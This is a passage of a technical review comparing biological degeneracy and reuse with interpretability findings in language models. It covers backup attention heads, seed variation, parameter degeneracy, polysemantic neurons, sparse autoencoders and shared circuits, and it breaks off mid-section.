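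But a superadditive effect does not prove degeneracy. It would also occur if A and B were copies, or if a task needed half of the brain's capacity for it and A and B each supplied a third. In the second case, losing either system would leave two thirds of the capacity, which is enough, but losing both would leave only one third, and neither system could do the task alone. To show that A is sufficient, a researcher would have to remove B and anything else that might be helping.

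Patients with slow-growing brain tumours often keep functions that sudden damage to the same tissue might have destroyed. Frisch (2014), in *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological*, notes that such tumours can reach several centimetres and first become apparent through seizures, not cognitive deficits. In scans of these patients, language tasks can activate areas they do not normally activate, such as Brodmann area 46. Frisch counts this as degeneracy. But the new area may have acquired the function while the tumour grew, and so could not have substituted for the damaged area beforehand. Changes that appear during an operation, which Frisch also mentions, are better evidence for an existing alternative, because there is little time for extensive rewiring.

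Geneticists face the same problem when they delete a gene in an animal. *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* warns that researchers can misread the results because the animal's body compensates continually. An animal without the gene may look normal even if the gene contributes to the function in other animals.

### One rhythm from many circuits

Different animals can also perform the same function with differently tuned circuits. The pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons in crabs and lobsters, drives a rhythm in part of the stomach. Its pacemaker neurons inhibit two types of follower neuron, and the cells fire in a regular order. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder asked how precisely the circuit has to be tuned.

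They built about 20 million computer models of the circuit, varying seven synaptic strengths and the electrical properties of three classes of neuron. They then compared each model's rhythm with recordings from animals on fifteen criteria. According to Paclet and Duprat's account, about 2% of the models, or roughly 400,000, met all fifteen. Their synaptic strengths varied by up to a factor of 100, though one synapse was always weak. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* reports that recordings from animals also show the same rhythm in circuits with different properties.

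This makes it risky to average across animals. Suppose a rhythm requires two strengths whose product is 1. One animal has 0.5 and 2, and another has 2 and 0.5. Both strengths average 1.25, which gives a product of about 1.56, so the averaged strengths would not produce the rhythm.

Prinz and colleagues tested each model under one set of conditions, so their simulations do not show whether the circuits would respond differently to a disturbance. Paclet and Duprat describe a later experiment by Powell and colleagues (2021) that tested this in another circuit of the crab's stomach. The experimenters could start its rhythm by stimulating a particular neuron or by applying a peptide. The two methods produced similar rhythms through different mechanisms. A hormone affected the two rhythms differently, even though it acted on the same electrical current in the same neuron both times, while input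 from a sensory neuron affected them similarly. By Paclet and Duprat's test, the different responses to the hormone show that the two mechanisms are degenerate, which the sensory input alone would not have shown.

These crab studies concern different kinds of many-to-one mapping. The mechanisms in the stomach experiment are alternatives within one animal, while the parameter settings that Prinz and colleagues found are alternatives across a population. The lesion logic of Price and Friston applies only to alternatives within one system, because one crab's circuit does not take over when another crab's fails.

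### Self-repair when a transformer loses a head

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues, describes the clearest counterpart of the lesion problem in language models. The researchers studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences like the earlier example in which Tom gives a book to Anna. Three attention heads did most of the copying of the right name to the output. When the researchers replaced the output of these heads with an average, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before copied the name instead. The researchers called these other heads backup name movers.

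Tom McGrath, Matthew Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found evidence in *The Hydra Effect* that dropout does not fully explain the backups. Dropout switches off randomly chosen activations during training, which could lead a network to develop substitutes. But when the researchers ablated whole attention layers in a language model trained without dropout, later layers still compensated.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of one kind of sentence. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and it varied greatly between texts. Sometimes it overcorrected, leaving the right token with a higher score than before.

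Much of this compensation comes from mechanisms other than backup heads. One that Rushing and Nanda identified is normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its output. Suppose a head adds 3 units in the direction of the right answer, other components add 3 more, and the rest of the stream has length 8 at right angles to that direction. The stream's total length is 10, so the answer's share after rescaling is 6/10, or 0.6. Without the head, the length is about 8.5 and the share is 3/8.5, or about 0.35. If the length had stayed at 10, the share would have been 0.3. Rescaling has restored about a sixth of the loss, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda found that normalization could restore up to about 30% of a head's direct effect.

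In the other mechanism, neurons normally reduce the score of a token that earlier components have favoured. If a head adds 3 to the score and such a neuron subtracts 1, they contribute 2 together. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to reduce, so removing the head lowers the score by 2 instead of 3. Some attention heads do something similar. In *Copy Suppression*, Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the scores of words the model is about to repeat, and attributed 39% of the self-repair in the name task to this behaviour.

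The backup heads resemble biological degeneracy more closely than normalization and reduced suppression do. They can copy a name when the main heads do not, and they do something else, or very little, when the main heads are intact. Kocaoglu and Alexander similarly describe degeneracy as a part taking over a function it does not normally perform. Normalization and reduced suppression can make the effect of removing a head smaller than expected, but they are not degeneracy in the biological sense because nothing else performs the missing head's function.

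Backup heads have different weights from the main heads, but so do any two heads in a trained network. By Paclet and Duprat's test, backup and main heads would be degenerate if they copied names equally well on some sentences and diverged on others. The backup heads are nearly inactive in the intact model, which is one such divergence. A more convincing test would ablate all but one of the heads in the name-copying step, repeat this for each head, and vary the sentences.

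Unlike a recovering patient's brain, a transformer does not change its weights after an ablation, so any backup that compensates for the damage must already exist, as in Price and Friston's example. A researcher can therefore ablate the main heads and the backups in every combination and look directly for the superadditive effect. More recent work suggests that such alternatives may be common. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in very small networks trained on logical rules, and found that several different circuits in the same network could each reproduce its behaviour. However, such a list would count circuits that share most of their parts as separate, so a long list does not mean that the network has many independent ways of doing the task.

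### Networks trained from different seeds

A training seed is a number that determines a network's random starting weights and usually the order of its training data. Two networks that differ only in their seed can reach similar accuracy with different internal parts. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared models trained from five seeds. Only 1–5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models, meaning neurons whose activations rose and fell in similar ways across the same text.

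The models may still perform the same computation but spread it across their neurons differently, as Driscoll and colleagues' networks did. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, also changes a network's weights without changing its behaviour or what a biologist would call its mechanism.

Whether two networks solve a task in different ways can depend on how abstractly their algorithms are described, as research on modular addition shows. In this task a network adds numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2023) described two algorithms for it in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Both place the numbers on a circle. One adds the two numbers' angles, while the other averages their points and works out the answer from the midpoint. Small changes to the design or starting weights could determine which algorithm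 a network learned. But Gavin McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm. On that description, the networks share one method and differ in its details.

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ann Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation in 3,400 recurrent networks trained on four tasks. It compared the networks' weights, the way their activity changed over time, and their behaviour on inputs unlike those used in training. More complex tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their weights less alike. Larger networks were more alike in all three respects. A researcher who compared only the weights could therefore conclude that complex tasks have more varied solutions, although the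 activity suggests the opposite.

Testing the networks on unfamiliar inputs is close to what Paclet and Duprat ask for, because solutions that agree on the training task may diverge on those inputs. Variation across seeds parallels Prinz and colleagues' result and can count as degeneracy in the same sense, provided that the networks differ in more than the order of their neurons. But the alternatives exist in separate networks, so they give no single network a backup and do not explain why a network survives an ablation.

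### Many parameter settings for one function

In the mathematics of neural networks, degeneracy means that many settings of the parameters (the network's weights and constants) implement the same function. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes networks harder to understand, because a researcher sees one arbitrary setting out of many. The loss landscape is the network's error as a function of all its parameters.

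Different weights can make a neural network compute the same function. For example, a network that computes $f(x) = w_1w_2x$ has two weights, but only their product affects the output. The settings $(2, 3)$ and $(1, 6)$ both give $f(x) = 6x$, as does every other pair with a product of 6. Attention heads have the same property on a larger scale, because two of their weight matrices affect the output only through their product.

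To count the parameters that matter, Bushnaq and colleagues use a quantity from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of parameter settings near the trained one whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of its loss. The local learning coefficient is

$$\lambda = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\;\epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon),$$

which measures how quickly the volume shrinks as the permitted error $\epsilon$ gets smaller. Suppose that $m$ parameters each add a squared term to the loss and the others have no effect. The low-loss region then has a radius proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in $m$ dimensions, so $V$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{m/2}$ and $\lambda = m/2$. Doubling $\lambda$ gives the number of parameters that matter. For the network with two weights, $\lambda$ is ½ and the count is 1.

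Two networks can have the same average error while making different mistakes, so Bushnaq and colleagues replace the ordinary loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the original and altered networks on the training data. They also keep $\epsilon$ above zero so that networks that differ only by a little noise count as the same. The effective parameter count is twice the resulting coefficient. It depends on $\epsilon$, and how to choose $\epsilon$ is still an open problem.

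Bushnaq and colleagues identify three internal sources of freedom in a network's parameters. The activations in a layer may be linearly dependent, the gradients passed back to the layer during training may be linearly dependent, or several neurons may be active on exactly the same inputs. Redundancy can produce linearly dependent activations. If two neurons always have the same activation $z$, a later neuron that computes $2z + 3z$ could instead compute $z + 4z$ and give the same result. Only the sum of its two weights matters, so copies of a neuron create a free direction in the loss landscape. A large amount of parameter degeneracy may therefore reflect redundancy in the biological sense, or it may reflect only how the network's formula is written.

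George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues later measured the coefficient for each attention head of a small transformer during training, in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025). The values diverged as the heads took on different roles. The coefficient describes how complex a head is but does not show whether another head could replace it.

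Exact parameter degeneracy has little in common with biological degeneracy beyond the name. The settings $(2, 3)$ and $(1, 6)$ give the same answer for every possible input, and the network has only one of them at a time. The circuits in Prinz and colleagues' simulations also differed in their parameters, but their behavior matched only approximately and under one set of conditions.

Parameter settings that produce the same outputs only on the training data are closer to the biological case. If a neuron is never active on that data, a researcher can make small changes to its incoming weights without affecting the behavioural loss, but a new input might activate the neuron in the original network and not in the altered one, or vice versa. The two networks would then resemble two crabs that have the same rhythm but respond differently to a hormone.

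## Polysemantic neurons in language models

Of the parts of a neural network, a polysemantic neuron most resembles a multi-purpose brain region. Until recently, most interpretability researchers thought neurons were typically polysemantic, and many stopped studying networks neuron by neuron for that reason. Several studies from 2026 suggest that most neurons in current language models have simpler roles, though researchers disagree about how much simpler.

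### The cat-and-car neuron

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classification network, that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To find out what such a neuron responds to, researchers can run many images through the network and collect the top-activating examples, those that activate the neuron most. They can also start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the image activates the neuron strongly.

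AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the interpretation that most researchers accepted, that a neuron responding to both cats and cars happened to acquire both responses, although cats and cars share no underlying feature. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, which researchers observe in a neuron's responses. Evidence that neurons respond to several things is therefore not yet evidence for any particular cause.

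Top-activating examples can also mislead, because they show only a neuron's strongest responses in one dataset. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to have one clear meaning in one dataset and a different one in another.

### Scoring a description of a neuron

Looking at examples by hand is slow, so in 2023 Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the process.

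1. A language model reads passages marked with the neuron's activations and writes a short description of what activates it.
2. A model that has only the description guesses the neuron's activation at each token of some text.
3. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

A description can score fairly high even when the neuron has more than one meaning. Suppose a neuron is active on 1% of tokens because they are Korean and on another 1% because they belong to DNA sequences, always at the same strength. A description that mentions only Korean produces a correlation of about 0.70, although it misses half of what the neuron responds to. A broader description, such as "strings unlike ordinary English", covers both cases but wrongly predicts activity on French and computer code. *NeuronScope* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for forcing a single description on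 every neuron, which leads to vague generalizations like this one, and for not checking the description against the neuron's responses and revising it.

The early scores were low. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the OpenAI project's most generous measure. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), a rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from old, small models, and because a low score can reflect a poor description as well as a messy neuron.

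### Sparse autoencoders and their limits

Anthropic concluded that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding, and used a sparse autoencoder to look for better ones. The autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$, converts it into a longer list of feature strengths $f$, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b.$$

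ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ and $c$ are constants. In a common version, training adjusts the weights to minimize

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j,$$

where the first term penalizes inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalizes using many features at once. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ and the number of features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ gives the direction of one feature. If cats and cars activate the same neuron but different sets of other neurons, the autoencoder can assign them separate features.

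The features depend on these choices. One problem is splitting, in which a feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower features in a larger one. Another is absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond to some cases because a more specific feature responds instead. For example, a feature for words that start with L may fail to respond to "lion" because there is a separate feature for lions. The features also depend on the random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30% of the features appeared under different training seeds.

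Features can also look meaningful in networks that have learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for testing many voxels at once. Interpretability researchers can guard against a similar mistake by running the same analysis on an untrained network, as Prince and colleagues did when they searched for face units.

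### Circuits made of neurons

An autoencoder is worth using only if its features describe a network better than the network's own neurons do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this by comparing the sizes of circuits found using features with those found using neurons. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the experiments on two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

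The task was to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and after "The secretary near the cars" it should prefer "has". Arora and colleagues used four sentence patterns of this kind. For each pattern, they selected a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others.

Let $m$ be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference remains when only the circuit $C$ works normally and every other unit has its average activation:

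$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model})-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(\varnothing)$ is the value when all units have their average activations. If the full model scores 4, the averaged model scores 0 and the circuit alone scores 3.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. If the score then falls to 0.2, 5% of the preference remains, so little of it depends on units outside the circuit. This test would reveal the kind of backup that hid the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small.

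About 100 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough to control its choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The circuit was about as small and faithful as those built from autoencoder features.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the output of a whole layer of neurons rather than individual activations. In this model, that output is a list of 4,096 numbers, each a weighted sum over 14,336 neurons, which hides the neurons' separate contributions much as a voxel does. Circuits made from individual activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from these sums. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a better method for estimating how much each neuron contributes to the score. The method replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that hold for the current input.

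They then traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They used the method to find 257 important neurons, then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing any group except the one for the general idea of a state changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 questions of this type, changing the activity of one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

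The capital neuron has a clear role in these questions, but the experiment does not show what it does in other texts. Each neuron in a small circuit for one task could also belong to circuits for many other tasks. Choosing 23 neurons with good descriptions also does not establish how many of the other 234 make sense individually.

### One main job for each sign

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a broader claim about what neurons do across all kinds of text. It depends on a feature of recent language models. In many of them, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

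$$g_i(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(u_i\cdot x)\,(v_i\cdot x).$$

SiLU stays close to zero when its input is well below zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor can make the activation positive or negative. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector $w_i$ to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. Cammarata treats the two signs as separate poles and describes each one.

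In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The percentage of neurons with only one job must be lower than 90%. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and some of those would still be polysemantic by the older standard because the two jobs would be unrelated.

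The estimate also depends on the threshold between strong and weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. A neuron for the *Titanic* was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, but its functions seemed unrelated because the analysis tool looked only at the preceding text.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role expands during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended this to "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself". The phrase does not contain "iy", so the two look unrelated to someone who does not know this history.

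Cammarata also rejects the standard interpretation of the early image network. The cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarizing coverage in *MIT Technology Review*. This resembles Vinken and colleagues' explanation of why face cells respond to clocks. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were easy to interpret in the new version. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of neurons that combined unrelated concepts.

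These results seriously challenge the old view, but Cammarata presents them as a working hypothesis, and people can usually find some link between two things if they look for one. A good test would be to show the neuron isolated V shapes, and then cats and cars without them. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton could be right even if Cammarata is too, because knowing what each neuron responds to does not explain how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

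Goodfire's follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. It used AI agents to describe neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a neuron's description, a judge could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, since the description "Colorado" would probably pass even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's weather. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

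Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire grouped each neuron's strong activations by how other components caused and used them. Most neurons had one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron that responded mainly to Colorado also had a rare group of activations related to tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### What a neuron adds to the model's output

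A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a single effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, therefore examines what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", but someone who studied only its inputs might call it polysemantic. An automated description based on its inputs does not mention that name.

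Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

The result covers only concepts that a neuron contributes at once, so a neuron that contributed one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another would not count against it. This could happen even though a neuron's output vector is fixed, because later components may treat different amounts of the same vector differently. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt designed the vector to do this, so the experiment shows that a direction can have several effects, but not that this happens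 in ordinary neurons.

Facts were spread over many neurons, so Shone and Dunlap usually had to change a large number of neurons before the model got a fact wrong. These neurons did, however, generally represent concepts related to the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that individual neurons could detect harmful text without any training, and did so better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The trained classifiers should not have had this advantage if each kind of harm had its own neuron that responded to all of it and nothing else.

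### How many neurons each token needs

Tigges and colleagues studied how many neurons a model uses at a time by setting weak activations to zero. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. The experts chosen for a token had a combined 4,096 neurons in each layer. When the researchers kept only the 320 with the strongest activations, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by just 2.9%.

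In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In each family of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rose.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
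|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's figure also leaves out a shared expert that is always active. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8% for the chosen experts alone.

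The router could explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, the neurons there will seem to specialize in law because they rarely receive anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and neurons measured within those groups looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied.

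These counts are compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because a model can need 286,000 neurons for one token even if each neuron has a single function. They are also compatible with Arora and colleagues' circuit of about 100 neurons. That circuit accounts for the choice between two forms of a verb, with everything else held at its average, whereas inneratom-ai measured what a model needs to predict the next token in ordinary text.

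testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern, about the texts on which researchers test neurons. A neuron may have a clear role in familiar text and behave differently on gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Those are the cases in which an explanation would be most useful for safety. The same problem affects brain imaging, where a region can look specialized because the experimenter tried only a few tasks.

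### Clean neurons and superposition

Even if most neurons respond to only one feature, a network can still represent features in superposition. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, which all add their output vectors to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, so the output vectors have to overlap.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but doubts that it occurs among the neurons. One reason is that overlapping features interfere with each other, so overlap at every stage would create too much noise. Another is that the stream needs compression more than the neurons do. If this is right, the old inference from superposition to polysemantic neurons was mistaken, even though superposition is real. The argument is mostly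 theoretical, but it would explain how Arora and colleagues found small circuits without an autoencoder.

The 2026 findings weaken the comparison between polysemantic neurons and multi-purpose brain regions. They treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, much as Fedorenko and colleagues separated language voxels from their neighbours in Broca's area. In both cases, a part that seemed to have several functions looks more specialized under finer measurement. But a code can still be distributed even if each unit has only one meaning. In Shone and Dunlap's study, for example, facts are spread over many related neurons.

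The John neuron fits Anderson's account of reuse better than the older idea of unrelated features that happen to share a neuron. It does one thing, making "John" more likely, and the model uses it for both software and scripture. This kind of reuse could be common even in a network with very few polysemantic outputs. Measuring it requires comparing the circuits for different tasks, because even an accurate description of one neuron does not list the tasks that depend on it.

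## Circuit components shared between tasks in transformers

The closest equivalent of Anderson's reuse in a transformer is an attention head or neuron that belongs to the circuits of several tasks and performs the same operation in each. Researchers can look for such reuse by tracing the circuits for two tasks in one model, comparing their components, and then intervening on the ones they share.

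### A circuit for names and colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) is the best-known comparison of this kind. It compares the name task, in which a model must work out that Tom gives the book to Anna, with a task about coloured objects. The prompt for the second task gives a solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The tasks look different, but both require the model to choose between candidates in the text and copy one.

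The researchers used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on the colour task. The medium model preferred the right name in all 1,000 test sentences but answered only 49.6% of 1,000 colour questions correctly. It always named one of the three listed colours, but often chose the wrong one.

Merullo and colleagues used path patching to find the circuits. Unlike ordinary patching, it isolates a head's effect on a chosen target by holding the other later heads at their original values. They first found the heads that most affected the model's answer, then the heads that most affected those, and so on back through the network.

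| Step | Name task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads detect the repeated name | Heads detect the repeated object |
| 2 | Inhibition heads steer later heads away from the repeated name | Content gatherer heads carry information about the object to the end of the prompt |
| 3 | Mover heads copy the other name | Mover heads copy a colour |

The two circuits had 32 heads between them, counting the most important 2% of heads at each stage, and 25 of these (78%) belonged to both. Three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, appeared only in the name circuit, and three content gatherer heads appeared only in the colour circuit. The two most important mover heads in the colour task, which accounted for 28% and 13% of the preference for the right colour, also copied names.

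Other tasks overlapped much less. A circuit for choosing a plausible end year for an event shared 3 of its 18 components (16.7%) with the name circuit and 4 (22.2%) with the colour circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities shared 4 of its 16 components (25%) with both, although these included four of its seven mover heads. These percentages are shares of one circuit. Calculated as a share of two circuits combined, as the 78% was, the overlap between the end-year and colour circuits would be only about 10%.

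### Repairing the colour circuit

The three inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy on the colour task |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
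| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The model made no new mistakes. However, the researchers needed to know the right answers to decide where the heads should attend. A head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to is bound to help if it attends to wrong answers.

The inhibition heads' effect on the mover heads is better evidence of reuse. The mover heads' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7 points, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Inhibition heads affect mover heads in the same way in the name task, so the connection between the two groups works for both names and colours, even though the model does not use it effectively for colours on its own.

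### When the heads change but the algorithm stays

The overlap was smaller in larger models. Of the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on the answer in each task, GPT-2 large had five in common and GPT-2 XL had none. But five of GPT-2 XL's ten name-task heads still behaved as mover or negative mover heads on colour questions, even though they were not among the ten with the greatest direct effect in that task.

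Heads can also exchange roles as a model trains. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traces circuits in the Pythia models, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training on 300 billion tokens. In a model with 160 million parameters, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences, such as "Thursday" to "Friday", lost that behaviour while another head gained it. The model's performance stayed fairly stable.

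To test whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the name task depended on the expected types of head. They divided the effect of ablating those heads by the effect of ablating everything that could have contributed to the step. The final step, in which heads copy the right name or suppress the wrong one, scored above 70%, and the other steps generally scored above 50%. None of the scores shifted sharply when heads changed roles. However, they tested the algorithm only on the name task, and harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

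A list of shared heads can underestimate how much two circuits have in common, because a model can perform the same steps with different heads at different points in training.

### Addition outside arithmetic

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses features. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces a model's neurons with a larger set of more interpretable features (here, 30 million) trained to approximate the neurons' output. Researchers can then trace which features influence one another on a given prompt.

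When the model computes 36 + 59, one active feature represents adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and it leads the model towards an answer that ends in 5. The same feature is active in text with no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, for example, it helped the model predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45.

The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The feature thus performs the same operation in a citation as in a sum.

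The model can also use the result of that operation in different ways. Features for 4 + 5 normally make the answer "9" more likely, but in (4 + 5) × 3 they also feed into a multiplication that gives 27. This is close to Anderson's idea that one working can have several uses.

Lindsey and colleagues also found features shared across languages. They asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and examined 27 features in the parts of the circuits that seemed independent of language. Twenty were active in all three languages, but only ten were influential enough to remain in all three simplified circuits. When the researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. This required six times the features' normal activation.

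These features belong to the replacement model, so their reuse does not show that particular neurons are reused. The method also gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Comparing circuits across many tasks

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for specialized neurons across 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. Fedorenko, whose studies separated neighbouring regions in Broca's area, co-led the work. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, the researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to each task and selected the top 0.1%. Tasks in the same domain shared an average of 12.9% of these neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Ablating the neurons for one task reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other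 tasks in its domain and by 2.5% on tasks outside it.

Some of the overlap within domains came from near-duplicate tasks, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. But tasks as different as mathematics and computer code also shared more neurons with each other than with tasks in other domains. In GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, the only division was between language and everything else. This suggests that shared vocabulary alone does not produce the finer divisions.

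In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that the result depends on the size of the components. They studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and built each circuit twice, once from attention heads and whole layers of neurons, and once from single neurons. A task's circuit consisted of the components that were important in at least half of its examples. Each cell in the table gives the results of two methods for estimating importance.

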